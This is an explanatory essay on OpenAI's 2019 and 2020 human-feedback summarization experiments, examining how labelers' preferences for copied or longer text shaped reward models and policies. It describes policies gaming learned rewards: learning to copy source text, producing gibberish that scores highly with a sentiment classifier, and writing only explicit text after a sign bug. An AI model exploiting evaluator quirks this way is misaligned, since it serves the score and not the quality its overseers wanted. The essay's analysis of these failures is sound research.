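# Copying and Length as Evaluator Shortcuts in OpenAI's 2019 and 2020 Human-Feedback Experiments

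## How human comparisons were turned into a training signal

In 2019 and 2020, researchers at OpenAI trained language models to summarize text by showing people, called labelers, several summaries, asking which was best, and rewarding the models for writing summaries like the ones chosen. *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) reported that labelers favored summaries that copied whole sentences from the source, and that the models learned to copy. *Learning to summarize with human feedback* (2020) reported that labelers tended to favor longer summaries, and that the models' summaries grew to the maximum length allowed.

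A labeler can check in seconds whether a summary copies the source or fills the available space. A labeler who relies on such a cue instead of assessing the quality in question is taking an evaluator shortcut. The choice may still be right, since sentences copied from an article are usually true and a longer summary has room for more of the story. It is hard to tell from the finished models alone how far the labelers erred and how far they judged sensibly, because a labeler's choice passes through two rounds of training before it affects a summary.

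### From a choice to a score

A language model assigns probabilities to the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Multiplying those probabilities along a text gives the probability of the whole text. Given a Reddit post or news article $x$, the model therefore defines a probability $\pi(y|x)$ for every possible summary $y$. In this setting, researchers call the model that writes the summaries the policy. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) and *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) used the same basic loop: researchers sampled outputs, had labelers choose among them, fit a second model to the choices, and trained the policy to produce outputs that the second model scored highly. This method is now called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

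In 2019, labelers supplied by Scale AI picked the best of four candidate summaries of each text. Showing four let them judge more summaries for each text they read. An earlier version had asked for ratings from 1 to 10, but good labelers used the scale differently from one another, and scores drifted as the model's output changed. In 2020, labelers compared two summaries at a time, drawn from the current policy, earlier models and human writers.

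Reinforcement learning needs scores for a million summaries or more, far too many for people to supply, so the researchers trained a stand-in. The reward model starts as a copy of the language model with a new final layer that outputs one number, $r(x,y)$, for a text and a summary of it. Training adjusts the model until its scores predict the labelers' choices. For the four-way choices of 2019 the loss, meaning the quantity that training makes as small as possible, is

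$$\text{loss}(r) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{S}\left[\log\frac{\exp r(x,y_b)}{\exp r(x,y_0)+\exp r(x,y_1)+\exp r(x,y_2)+\exp r(x,y_3)}\right]$$

Here $S$ is the set of collected judgments, $y_0$ to $y_3$ are the four summaries, $b$ is the number of the one the labeler chose, $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over the set, and $\exp$ raises the constant $e$, about 2.718, to the power of the score. The fraction converts the four scores into a probability for the labeler's choice. If the scores are 2, 1, 1 and 0 and the labeler picked the first summary, the fraction is 0.53. If the first score were 4 instead, the fraction would be 0.89. The logarithm of a probability is negative and approaches zero as the prediction improves, so the formula needs a minus sign if training is to minimize it. The paper omits the minus sign, presumably because of a typesetting error, since minimizing that version would give the labelers'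 favorites the lowest scores.

The loss of 2020 does the same job for pairs:

$$\text{loss}(r_\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_0,y_1,i)\sim D}\left[\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_i)-r_\theta(x,y_{1-i})\big)\right]$$

Here $\theta$ is the reward model's parameters and $D$ is the dataset of judgments. The preferred summary is $y_i$ and the other is $y_{1-i}$. The logistic function, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, turns the gap between the two scores into a probability. A gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. With two options, the 2019 formula reduces to this one.

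The loss depends only on the differences between scores, so adding ten points to every score would not change it. Both teams therefore had to fix the scale separately. Ziegler and colleagues set the scores to mean 0 and variance 1 on the starting model's outputs, and Stiennon and colleagues shifted them so that the human-written summaries averaged 0. Neither formula contains a term for accuracy, coverage or anything else that makes a summary good, and the data record which text won but not why. The reward model can therefore lower its loss by using any property of the text that helps predict the winner, whether labelers cared about that property or it merely correlated with something they cared about.

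### From a score to a policy

In the last step, the policy writes a summary, the reward model scores it, and Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) adjusts the policy in small steps so that summaries scoring better than expected become more probable. The 2019 runs used two million summaries and the 2020 runs used one million. The reward model scores each summary as a whole, not sentence by sentence.

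Unchecked, this process can lead into kinds of text that no labeler has ever judged, where the scores mean little. Both teams therefore made a deduction from each score before the policy learned from it:

$$R = r - \beta\log\frac{\pi}{\rho}$$

Here $r$ is the reward model's score for a summary, $\pi$ is the probability that the policy gives that summary, $\rho$ is the probability that the starting model gave it, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the deduction. The policy is trained to raise $R$, the reward left after the deduction. If training has made a summary ten times as probable, its reward falls by about $2.3\beta$, because the natural logarithm of 10 is about 2.3. The deduction is called a KL penalty because the logarithm of $\pi/\rho$, averaged over the policy's own output, equals the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from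 another. The penalty also discourages the policy from settling on a single way of writing.

The 2020 training started from a supervised model, which the team had fine-tuned to imitate human-written summaries. The main 2019 runs skipped that stage and started from GPT-2, a general language model that OpenAI had trained on web text, so the labelers' choices provided nearly all the summarization training those policies received.

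Because a penalty only limits the drift, both teams also asked labelers to judge newer outputs. In 2019, labels arrived during policy training, and the researchers refitted the reward model 19 times. In 2020, the team sent outputs to labelers in large batches, which left more time to check the labelers' work, and refitted the reward model on all the labels collected so far.

| | Ziegler and colleagues, 2019 | Stiennon and colleagues, 2020 |
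|---|---|---|
| Size of policy | 774 million parameters | 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters |
| Human judgments for summarizing | 60,000 four-way choices | 64,832 pairs |
| Source texts in training | Reddit posts or news articles | Reddit posts |
| Length of summary | Ends at a line break between tokens 55 and 75 | Under 48 tokens |
| $\beta$ | 0.03 for Reddit, 0.1 for news | 0.05 |

In the 2019 setup, a summary with no line break between tokens 55 and 75 received a fixed score of −1, so the policy had little to gain by varying summary length. The 2020 setup had a maximum length but no minimum.

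### The texts and the yardsticks

Reddit users often end a long post with "TL;DR" ("too long; didn't read") and a sentence or two of summary. The TL;DR dataset contains about 3 million such posts, with the posters' own summaries as reference summaries. For the 2020 study, the researchers removed duplicates and kept only posts from forums that a general reader can follow, with reference summaries of 24 to 48 tokens. They restricted length partly to limit its effect on judgments of quality. The filtering left 123,169 posts, more than half of them from a single forum about relationships. The reinforcement learning step needs no reference summaries, so the researchers could use a larger set of 287,790 posts for it.

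The news articles come from a dataset built to test reading comprehension. For *Teaching Machines to Read and Comprehend*, Hermann, Kočiský and colleagues (2015) collected about 93,000 articles from CNN and 220,000 from the Daily Mail, because both websites ran a few bullet points alongside each story that could be turned into fill-in-the-blank questions. Other researchers later joined the bullets together and used them as reference summaries. *Get To The Point* (See, Liu and Manning, 2017) reports an average of 781 tokens per article and 56 per summary, and notes that some sets of bullets work as self-contained summaries while others just pick out a few interesting details. So nobody wrote the reference summaries in either dataset to the instructions that OpenAI's labelers later received.

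An extractive summary consists of passages taken from the source, usually whole sentences, while an abstractive summary may rephrase the source. Hermann and colleagues described the news bullets as abstractive. Copying appeals to a weak writer, human or machine, because a copied sentence is already grammatical, and it is accurate unless the change of context makes it misleading. Rephrasing lets a summary generalize and compress, but it can also introduce errors.

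The simplest extractive summary is lead-3, the first three sentences of the source. It is a strong baseline for news because journalists tend to put the most important information first. It is less suited to Reddit posts, which may open with a greeting or an apology for their length.

Before human comparisons came into use, researchers mostly scored summaries automatically with ROUGE, short for Recall-Oriented Understudy for Gisting Evaluation. Lin (2004), in *ROUGE*, defined it as a family of measures that count the units a summary shares with human-written ones. ROUGE-1 counts shared words, ROUGE-2 counts shared pairs of adjacent words, and ROUGE-L measures the longest sequence of words that occurs in both texts in the same order. These measures can give a good summary a low score. See and colleagues give the example of a CNN story whose reference summary reads "cnn investigation uncovers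 the business inside a human smuggling ring". The sentence "smugglers profit from desperate migrants" is a fair summary of the same story but scores zero because it shares no words with the reference. A reference summary contains only one of the many good ways to rephrase an article, so ROUGE tends to reward the original wording and the opening sentences. An automatic measure can thus favor copying too, and the OpenAI teams had good reason to ask people instead.

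### Where a shortcut can arise

A bias toward copied or longer text can come from the labelers, the reward model, or the policy's training. The source matters because a remedy for one may do nothing for the others.

A labeler who has to compare four summaries of a 500-token post, with more posts waiting, may pick the summary whose sentences look familiar. A reward model that fits the labels well will then reproduce this habit, and a larger or better reward model will reproduce it more exactly. Clearer instructions and closer checking are more likely to prevent this. Researchers can look for the problem by judging a sample of the same comparisons themselves and computing the agreement rate, the share of cases in which two judges choose the same summary. However, a low rate doesn't show which judge is right, and two judges who share a shortcut will have a high rate.

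A reward model can learn a shortcut even from careful labels. Suppose labelers reward completeness, and the more complete of two summaries is usually also the longer one. A model that scores summaries partly by length will predict their choices fairly well. It will fail on pairs where the shorter summary is better, but the training data may contain few of those. Stiennon and colleagues attribute their reward model's imperfections to its limited capacity and to the small number of comparisons it was trained on, which came from a fairly narrow range of summaries. Researchers can test for this failure by editing summaries so that the better version is shorter, then comparing the model's scores with fresh human choices.

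Reinforcement learning can then magnify a leaning from either source. For a fixed reward, Ziegler and colleagues give the policy that would do best under the KL penalty:

$$\pi_{\text{opt}}(y|x) \propto \rho(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The best policy multiplies each of the starting model's probabilities by a factor that grows exponentially with the score. Two summaries might start out equally probable, with one scoring 0.1 higher only because it is longer. Under the pairwise formula, that gap corresponds to labelers choosing the longer summary 52.5% of the time. With $\beta$ at 0.05, the best policy writes the longer summary $e^2$, or about 7.4, times as often as the other. Training may not reach this optimum, but it pushes the policy toward it, so a preference too weak to notice in the labels can become obvious in the output. Having the same labelers evaluate the output may not expose the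 problem. Ziegler and colleagues warned that such an evaluation shows only how well the policy fits those labelers, and that training gives the policy an incentive to exploit quirks of the labeling process.

### Length bias and length confounds

Suppose system A writes summaries of about 45 tokens, system B writes summaries of about 30, and labelers prefer A's 60% of the time. That figure doesn't show whether A's summaries are better written or just longer. A difference in length that leaves the cause of a preference unclear is called a length confound. It exists even if every labeler judges perfectly, because A's 15 extra tokens may contain a fact that the reader needs.

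If labelers prefer one of B's summaries after it has been padded with a sentence that only restates what the summary already says, they have a length bias, a preference for longer text beyond what its content warrants. Having both systems write to the same length removes the confound and keeps the bias from swaying that comparison, but the same labelers will still be biased in the next one.

In one set of analyses, Stiennon and colleagues compared only summaries that a single policy had written at the same temperature (the setting that controls how random the sampling is), so that neither summary in a pair came from a better system. How often labelers chose the longer summary in these pairs is better evidence of their taste for length than comparisons between systems are, although the longer summary may still contain more of the story.

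## Text continuation in 2019: style tasks with length held fixed

Ziegler and colleagues also tried their method on two tasks simpler than summarizing. The policy read an excerpt of 32 to 64 tokens from BookCorpus, a large collection of fiction, and wrote the next 24 tokens. Labelers then picked the most "positive and happy" of four continuations in the first task and the most "vividly descriptive" of four in the second. A rule kept all the continuations to about the same length, so these tasks show what labelers and policies did when they could not choose a longer text.

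The researchers had already fine-tuned GPT-2 on BookCorpus. The starting model therefore wrote passable fiction, and the labels only had to change its style.

### The instructions

In the sentiment task, labelers were to consider the moods of all the characters, the narrator's mood, and the mood implied by events. They were to treat sexually explicit or otherwise offensive text as strongly negative, even if its tone was cheerful. In the descriptiveness task, they were to judge both the quantity and the vividness of physical details, favoring text that gave a strong sense of how the scene looked, sounded or smelled. Details about abstract facts did not count. Labelers also learned from about 50 comparisons that the researchers had labeled themselves, so the written instructions don't completely define either task.

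If length had not been fixed, the word "quantity" in the instructions would have been a problem. A continuation twice as long has room for twice as many details, and a labeler who chose it for its extra details would have been following the instructions.

Neither set of instructions required the continuation to make sense after the excerpt. Ziegler and colleagues relied on the KL penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic, and they adjusted its strength during training to hold the policy at a chosen KL divergence from the starting model. The target was 6 nats for descriptiveness and 10 for sentiment, where a nat is the unit of KL divergence under natural logarithms. At 6 nats, the policy gives its own continuations about 400 times the probability that the starting model gave them, on a geometric average. At 10 nats the factor is about 22,000, which works out to about 1.5 per token over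 24 tokens.

### A narrow band of lengths

Hugging Face's *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2023), a reproduction of the code OpenAI released, describes how the length rule works. The policy always writes 24 tokens. The program cuts the text at the first period at or after token 16, and the reward model scores what remains. If there is no period between tokens 16 and 24, the program replaces the score with −1. For the continuations that labelers saw, the researchers kept sampling until a period fell in that range, so labelers never judged a text that broke the rule.

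On the reward model's scale, −1 is one standard deviation below the starting model's average. Early in training, missing the period lowered the policy's reward about as much as writing a rather poor continuation. The reduction was larger once the policy was scoring well above average.

Continuations could still differ in length under the rule. *Preference learning for ABC music generation*, by the pseudonymous writer gwern (2019), includes a patch that adapts OpenAI's code to folk tunes and shows the original settings. According to a comment beside one of them, it ensures that completions are at least 16 tokens long. The longest continuation could thus be 50% longer than the shortest, so a labeler who preferred length could favor a continuation with up to eight more tokens. The published samples give little sign that the policy took advantage of this. Nine sentiment continuations from a trained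 policy average about 16 words, compared with about 15 for nine from the starting model.

Ziegler and colleagues call the period a crude approximation of the end of a sentence. Some samples stop mid-speech, with the quotation marks still open. Cutting samples at a period probably did little harm, since the cut applied equally to every model that labelers compared.

Because length was fixed, a policy could not raise its score by writing longer text, as the summarizing policies of 2020 could, but it could still change the content. In the descriptiveness task, the obvious way to score well was to replace dialogue and plot with physical detail, which the instructions asked for. A policy could also reuse whatever phrases scored well.

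### What 5,000 comparisons achieved

The researchers collected labels in two ways. In offline collection, labelers judged only the starting model's continuations, and the reward model stayed fixed afterward. In online collection, labelers kept judging new continuations from the policy as it trained. To compare two models, the researchers showed three labelers two continuations from each model for each of 1,024 excerpts. Each labeler chose the best of the four, and the model with the majority of votes won that excerpt.

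| The policy trained on 5,000 offline comparisons, against | Sentiment: share of excerpts won | Descriptiveness: share of excerpts won |
|---|---|---|
| The starting model | 88% | 86% |
| A policy trained on a review classifier | 77% | Not applicable |
| A policy trained on 20,000 offline comparisons | 48% | 47% |
| A policy trained on 5,000 online comparisons | 50% | 48% |

The 86% in the paper's introduction is probably the figure for descriptiveness, although the sentence seems to be about sentiment because it goes on to compare the result with the classifier. OpenAI's announcement gives 88% for sentiment and 86% for descriptiveness, in line with the table.

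Four times as many labels brought no clear gain. With 1,024 excerpts, chance can move a result near 50% by about three points in either direction, and all the figures in the last two rows fall within that range. Ziegler and colleagues printed no error bars because they had no estimate of the variation between training runs, which they considered the largest source of variation. They saw performance fall off only below 5,000 labels. The evidence for that drop is weak, because they attributed the poor performance of a descriptiveness policy trained on 2,500 labels to randomness in the reinforcement learning.

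"Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences" suggests that the style tasks needed so few labels because a pretrained language model already represents much of what it takes to recognize sentiment. Earlier work had found that such models can learn to classify sentiment from a handful of examples.

The comparison with the review classifier best shows what the labels added. The classifier was a small model trained to tell positive Amazon reviews from negative ones. The researchers used its score directly as the reward for a second policy, whose continuations often sound like reviews. After an excerpt about a local politician, one ends by recommending the story: "I love that story. You should read it again." Another has a character declare a love for "this whole room". Labelers preferred the policy trained on human choices for 77% of the excerpts, so their choices must have reflected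 more than a general liking for positive words.

According to OpenAI's announcement, all these percentages come from the same labelers who supplied the training data, so they are weak evidence that anyone else would find the continuations happier or more vivid. The researchers often disagreed with the labelers about which sentiment continuation was best.

### Smiles, eyes and heads

The paper prints nine sentiment continuations from each of three models, three for each of three randomly chosen excerpts. Seven of the nine from the policy trained on human choices mention a smile. Two of the classifier-trained policy's nine do, and none of the starting model's. (The caption attributes the first group to the descriptiveness model. This is an apparent slip, since the main text prints some of the same samples as sentiment continuations.)

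In one excerpt, three people who have been discussing terrified villagers approach a constable at a police station, and in all three of the trained policy's continuations the constable smiles at them. In another, the starting model has one character tell another to fight, while the trained policy has people smiling at each other. The two continuations without a smile both praise a local politician, once for a good sense of humor and once for being "a really cute guy".

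The instructions told labelers to consider the characters' moods, and a smile is a natural way to show a good mood in 16 words, so the smiles were not necessarily a shortcut. But a labeler can also spot a smile without working out what is happening in the story. A labeler who read all four continuations carefully would often have made the same choice as one who scanned them for a cheerful word, and the reward model's training data did not distinguish between the two.

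In the descriptiveness task, all nine samples from the trained policy mention a part of the body, compared with one of the nine from the starting model. Four of the trained policy's samples mention eyes and four mention heads. Wrinkled noses and pressed lips are physical details, so labelers who favored them were following their instructions, although the instructions also asked for the sounds and smells of a scene, and none of the trained policy's samples mentions a smell. One continuation is harder to defend because its narrator recalls being told to "keep my eyes open and my head clear", which names two parts of the body without describing either. A policy might well write this if its reward model had learned to reward descriptive vocabulary as well as description itself.

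These counts come from nine continuations of three excerpts, which are too few to estimate how often a policy used a device. Continuations of the same excerpt may also share a device because they continue the same scene. The researchers did not report such counts for the 1,024 excerpts in their evaluation.

If the habits were real, the method did little to discourage them. Labelers judge continuations of one excerpt at a time, and the reward model scores each continuation separately, so a detail that suits one story, such as a smile, isn't penalized for recurring in many others. Offline collection makes this worse because labelers see only the starting model's text, where the device may still be rare. Online collection lets them judge the policy's own output, but here labelers liked the resulting policies no better.

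### When the reward went wrong

Ziegler and colleagues also trained a policy on the review classifier's score with no KL penalty. It responded to every excerpt with gibberish such as "These These These sound flowed instantly". They trained another policy with a bonus for varied output in place of the penalty, and it produced different gibberish, including "Love this ride instantly". The classifier gave both policies a mean score of about 8, which corresponds to a 99.97% probability that a review is positive.

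No labeler chose these texts, and it is hard to imagine one doing so, so the experiment provides no evidence about human shortcuts. It shows that a learned score can fail badly on text unlike its training data, even when length is tightly limited.

The opposite failure occurred in the sentiment task, when a code change accidentally reversed the sign of the reward and the policy trained toward the continuations that labelers would like least. This would normally have produced incoherent text, but the bug also reversed the sign of the KL penalty, so the policy kept writing natural language. Because the instructions told labelers to rate sexually explicit text very low, the policy soon wrote nothing else, even when the excerpt was innocent. The researchers were asleep and found out only when training had finished. The result suggests that labelers had followed this instruction and that the reward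 model had learned it well, since explicit text had ended up at the very bottom of its scale.

### Rerunning the released code

For their Hugging Face reproduction, Shengyi Huang, Tianlin Liu and Leandro von Werra ran both OpenAI's original program and their own new version. They substituted similar datasets for some of OpenAI's data, which had been lost or corrupted. On both style tasks, the two programs produced nearly identical learning curves, which plot quantities such as reward during training. This is good evidence that the training procedure behaves as described, but it does not test the 88% and 86% preference rates, because Huang, Liu and von Werra did not ask people to compare the resulting continuations.

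A minor software difference could also change how far a policy drifted. Both versions of the program used Adam, a standard algorithm for updating a model's parameters, but they used different software libraries, which implement it slightly differently. With the same settings, one library's version made much larger changes early in training. The effect was worse for larger models. In one sentiment run, the divergence from the starting model reached 17.5 nats, when the target was 6.

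Summarization was harder to reproduce. A run took almost four days on hardware rented at about $31 an hour, for a total cost of nearly $3,000. The reward rose during training, but Hugging Face reports that the policy overfitted and that the copying described in the 2019 paper was difficult to obtain.

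## Summarization in 2019: labelers chose copied sentences

Ziegler and colleagues gave their summarizing policies a Reddit post or news article, cut to 500 tokens and followed by "TL;DR:", and let them write up to 75 more tokens. The policies learned to copy text from the post or article, which was the safest thing they could write.

For each kind of text, the main policy started from GPT-2 and learned from 60,000 comparisons collected online. The researchers also trained policies on 15,000 and 30,000 comparisons, another on 60,000 collected offline, and one that started from a supervised model.

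### What the instructions left out

Labelers were asked to read the text and select the best summary. The instructions defined a good summary as one that was useful, stated the important points accurately and made sense on its own. A summary was bad if it contained information that was not in the text or, for news, a quotation that did not appear word for word in the article. The instructions mentioned neither copying nor length. Ziegler and colleagues write in their main text that labelers were also told to penalize redundancy, but the instructions they print don't mention this. Labelers may have learned it from the roughly 100 example comparisons that the researchers had labeled for them.

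A copied sentence is very unlikely to have either of the listed faults, because it adds no information and any quotation in it is verbatim. A labeler who checked only for those faults would almost never have reason to reject a copy. Judging whether a summary states the important points takes longer, because the labeler has to read the whole text and decide what matters.

### Labelers preferred the policy to people, and lead-3 to the policy

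The researchers compared systems much as they had in the style tasks, by majority vote of three labelers on each of 1,024 texts, but the labelers saw only one summary from each system.

| The main policy against | Reddit posts: share won | News articles: share won |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 before training | 96% | 91% |
| The supervised model | 97% | 80% |
| The policy trained from the supervised model | 80% | 74% |
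| Reference summaries | 96% | 84% |
| Lead-3 | 45% | 40% |

Lead-3 did even better against the reference summaries, winning 97% of the Reddit comparisons and 89% of the news comparisons. So labelers preferred the first three sentences of a text both to a summary by a person who knew the story and to the output of a policy trained on their own choices.

As in the style tasks, the random choice of texts shifts win rates by only about three points either way, though training runs may differ by more. The main Reddit policy won 40% of posts against a policy trained on half as many comparisons, and the main news policy won 47% of articles against one trained on a quarter as many. The 45–55 loss to lead-3 may therefore be weak evidence about the method, but noise of this size can't explain a 96% win rate over human writers.

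Labelers comparing the main policy's summaries with lead-3 must sometimes have been choosing between nearly identical texts. Two of the three news summaries that the paper prints from the main policy consist of the article's first two sentences, and the researchers shortened lead-3 to two sentences where three would not fit. Such pairs pull the result toward 50%, which suggests that labelers favored lead-3 by more than 60–40 when the summaries clearly differed.

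ROUGE ranked the systems differently than the labelers did. Averaged over three versions of ROUGE, the main policy scored 11.2 on Reddit and 28.7 on news, below the supervised model's 11.9 and 31.1. The policy trained from the supervised model scored highest, with 12.5 and 31.6, but labelers preferred its summaries to the main policy's at most about a quarter of the time. ROUGE measures resemblance to the reference summaries, so it can't show whether the reference summaries were good. Still, the disagreement should have made both ROUGE and the labelers' choices harder to trust on their own. At the time, Rohin Shah welcomed the study's use of human evaluation in the *Alignment Newsletter*, a digest of AI safety research, calling it significantly more robust than any automated measure. The newsletter's summary of the study mentioned the lead-3 result but not the copying.

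### From rare copying to routine copying

OpenAI's announcement gives the percentage of each system's summary sentences that do not appear in the source. Subtracting that figure from 100 gives the percentage copied whole.

| Sentences copied whole | Reddit posts | News articles |
|---|---|---|
| Reference summaries | 1.1% | 3.3% |
| GPT-2 before training | 3.7% | 8.3% |
| The supervised model | 3.1% | 16.4% |
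| The policy trained from the supervised model | 6.0% | 30.4% |
| The main policy | 71.0% | 97.5% |

Some earlier summarizers had a component for copying words from the source. GPT-2 had none, so the main policy learned to copy entirely through training on labelers' choices.

The policy probably copied from Reddit posts more than the 71% figure suggests, because a sentence counts as new if it differs from the source by one word. In one printed example, the post describes a singer's music as "not the most complicated technical death metal stuff out there". The policy's version differs only in dropping the word "complicated".

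The amount of copying is a poor guide to how strongly labelers favored it. On Reddit, training multiplied the odds that a sentence was a copy by about 64. A score advantage of 0.125 per copied sentence, an eighth of a standard deviation on the reward model's scale, would be enough to produce that increase. This follows from the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty with $\beta$ at 0.03, since $e^{0.125/0.03}$ is about 64. Training may fall short of the optimum, so the real advantage was probably larger. The policy trained from the supervised model began with about as much copying on Reddit as GPT-2 did and was also trained on 60,000 comparisons, yet only 6% of its sentences were copies, because its KL penalty held it close to a model that had learned to paraphrase.

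The main policy copied some kinds of openings much less often than others. It began with the first three words of the source in 28.3% of its Reddit summaries, but in only 0.2% when the post began with "hi", "hello", "hey", "ok", "okay" or "so". It did the same in 77.6% of its news summaries, but in only 1.4% when the article had a colon in its first three words, as in "Winner: Simon Wood took home the TV crown". Ziegler and colleagues call the policies "smart copiers" because of this selectivity.

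"Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences" adds that the reward model may not have contributed to skipping such preambles at all, because GPT-2 skipped them before any fine-tuning. The news results hint that it did contribute. Fine-tuning raised the odds that a summary opened with the article's first words about thirtyfold overall. The same increase on articles with preambles would have raised the share from GPT-2's 1.0% to about 23%, but the actual share was 1.4%. This evidence is weak because GPT-2's figure comes from about three articles out of 297. Labelers did not reward skipping preambles much in any case, since lead-3, which copies an article's first three sentences, includes every "hi" and "okay" in them and still won.

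### Accuracy explains part of the preference

Ziegler and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that copying was the easiest way for a policy to be accurate. Before training on human feedback, GPT-2 occasionally copied a sentence. These copies were accurate, while much of its other writing was not, so labelers who were following their instructions chose them. The second is that labelers looked for copying because they could spot it quickly.

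The researchers measured accuracy by reading 30 summaries per system for each dataset and counting those in which the source supported every statement. The main policy got 26 of 30 on Reddit and 29 of 30 on news. The paper's main text gives 90% and 95%, but these counts come to 87% and 97%. GPT-2 before fine-tuning got 6 of 30 on both datasets. The supervised model got 8 on Reddit and 19 on news, and the policy trained from it got 11 and 20. These two models often made false statements by swapping names or merging sentences.

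These counts allow a rough test. Suppose labelers cared only about accuracy, chose the accurate summary whenever exactly one of the two was accurate, and otherwise tossed a coin. If the main policy is accurate with probability $a$ and its rival with probability $b$, the main policy should win a share of

$$\frac{1}{2}+\frac{a-b}{2}$$

The researchers published no accuracy count for the reference summaries. OpenAI's announcement describes them as accurate, so the last row below counts them all as accurate.

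| The main policy against | Reddit: expected from accuracy alone | Reddit: actual | News: expected from accuracy alone | News: actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 before training | 83% | 96% | 88% | 91% |
| The supervised model | 80% | 97% | 67% | 80% |
| The policy trained from the supervised model | 75% | 80% | 65% | 74% |
| Reference summaries | 43% | 96% | 48% | 84% |

With samples of 30, the expected figures are uncertain by about five points. Accuracy accounts for more than half of the main policy's margin above 50% against each of the other models. A careful labeler guided only by the instructions would have chosen many of the same summaries. Models of this size paraphrased unreliably, and the labels correctly reflected that.

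If the reference summaries were accurate too, accuracy can't explain why labelers overwhelmingly preferred the main policy's summaries to them. On accuracy alone, the main policy should then have lost narrowly.

### The reference summaries and the quick rule

The researchers disagreed with the labelers, according to OpenAI's announcement, and found that the reference summaries were accurate and captured the overall message better. They concluded that the labelers had been judging something other than the quality the policy was supposed to learn. The announcement explains that labelers want to work fast, and that they can work very fast by following the rule "if the summary copies, then select it."

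Two printed examples show that that rule can lead to poor summaries. In one Reddit post, the writer argues that nobody yet knows what went wrong with some voting machines, and gives a made-up case introduced by "E.g." The main policy copied the case without the "E.g.", so its summary presents as fact that a machine recorded 120 votes when the election board received 100. The summary also breaks off mid-sentence. In their own summary, the poster says that neither side has any idea what the problem is.

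In the other post, someone who had watched a whole television series praises the early seasons and then complains at length about the last one. The main policy copied four consecutive sentences of praise. Each sentence is true to the post, but a reader of the summary would think that the writer recommended the series. The reference summary covers all seven seasons in 20 words and says that the last "sucked massively". Ziegler and colleagues do not report how labelers voted on either post.

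Labelers had good reasons to reject some reference summaries. The reference for the post about the singer reads, in full, "Emma music gud yes very love magic". It doesn't make sense on its own, as summaries were required to, so a careful labeler could easily prefer four sentences copied from the post.

On news, shortening the articles may have made the reference summaries look inaccurate. See and colleagues put the average article at 781 tokens, but the 2019 study cut articles to 500. The reference bullet points had been written for the whole article. If labelers saw only the shortened version, as the paper's description implies, a bullet about something after the cut contained "information that doesn't appear in the article", which the instructions told them to count as a fault. A copied sentence could not have this fault. This explanation is an inference, since the paper does not say how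 many reference summaries included material from after the cut. It would give labelers a legitimate reason for part of the 84%, though less so on Reddit, where posts are shorter.

A preference for lead-3 on news does not prove that a labeler was careless, since better-trained labelers shared it in 2020. The researchers had no direct evidence that labelers rushed. They published no record of how long labelers spent on each comparison, and no test in which labelers chose between a copied but unimportant sentence and an accurate paraphrase of the main point. They also gave no figures for their own preference for the reference summaries. They had often labeled results themselves during the project, but were uneasy about reporting their own votes and published only the accuracy counts.

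Labelers also couldn't use the rule "select the copy" when all four candidates copied, which must have been usual late in training on news. They then had to choose on other grounds, and may have chosen the candidate that began where the article began. That would fit both the 77.6% of summaries that opened with the article's first words and the success of lead-3.

### Labelers agreed with each other more than with the researchers

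The agreement rates are the best evidence that labelers shared some rule. Five labelers independently answered the same 5% of the questions. For each of two tasks, the researchers later selected 100 of these questions whose texts came from the starting model, and two researchers answered each one.

| How often two people chose the same text out of four | Sentiment | Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|
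| Random guessing | 25% | 25% |
| Two labelers | 38 ± 2% | 46 ± 2% |
| A researcher and a labeler | 44 ± 5% | 38 ± 5% |
| Two researchers | 62 ± 5% | 61 ± 5% |

In the Reddit figures, two labelers agreed more often than a labeler and a researcher did. If labelers were simply noisier than researchers, two labelers should agree less often, because both judgments would contain the extra noise. The sentiment figures fit that pattern.

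The size of the reversal is easier to judge with a simple model. Suppose a labeler judges as a researcher would in a share $p$ of cases and guesses at random in the rest, and call the rate of agreement between researchers $A$. Then

$$\text{researcher and labeler}=0.25+p\,(A-0.25), \qquad \text{two labelers}=0.25+p^2(A-0.25)$$

For sentiment, the table's 44% agreement between researchers and labelers implies a $p$ of about 0.51, so two labelers should agree 35% of the time. They actually agreed 38% of the time. For Reddit summaries, the 38% agreement between researchers and labelers implies a $p$ of about 0.36, so two labelers should agree only 30% of the time, but they agreed 46% of the time. Even if the true rate between researchers and labelers were 48%, ten points above the estimate, the model would predict only 40% agreement between labelers. Labelers apparently shared a standard that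 the researchers did not use.

Copying could have been that standard, even though GPT-2 seldom copied before training. Each set of four summaries contains about ten sentences. If 3.7% of sentences were copied and the copies were scattered at random, about three sets in ten would include at least one. If labelers always chose the summary with the copied sentence in those sets and agreed 30% of the time in the rest, their overall agreement would be a little over 50%. Choosing copies most of the time could therefore produce the observed 46%. A shared preference for something else, such as detail, could also produce it, since the agreement rates don't show what labelers had in common.

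Ziegler and colleagues report in the main text that researchers agreed with labelers 38% of the time on sentiment and 46% on Reddit summaries, but their table gives those figures for agreement between two labelers. If the main text is right and the table's two rows are switched, the evidence for a shared rule on Reddit disappears, because two labelers would then agree on Reddit summaries 38% of the time, almost exactly as the noise model predicts. The table is more likely to be right, because it lists every pairing with a margin of error, while the main text mentions two of the numbers in passing.

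Researchers agreed with each other only about 60% of the time on both tasks. Ziegler and colleagues point out that a labeler often has to choose among summaries with different faults, and that honest people weigh those faults differently. Because low agreement was normal, bad labelers were hard to spot.

### Length may have helped on Reddit

The main policy had to end its summaries at a line break between tokens 55 and 75. Ziegler and colleagues mention no minimum length for the reference summaries, and labelers apparently saw them at whatever length their writers had chosen. Word counts from the paper's six printed examples give a rough idea of the difference.

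| Printed example | Words in reference summary | Words in main policy's summary |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit: a favorite singer | 7 | 54 |
| Reddit: a television series | 20 | 56 |
| Reddit: voting machines | 35 | 62 |
| News: Google's phone service | 52 | 48 |
| News: a boxing match | 37 | 51 |
| News: a solar-powered plane | 27 | 50 |

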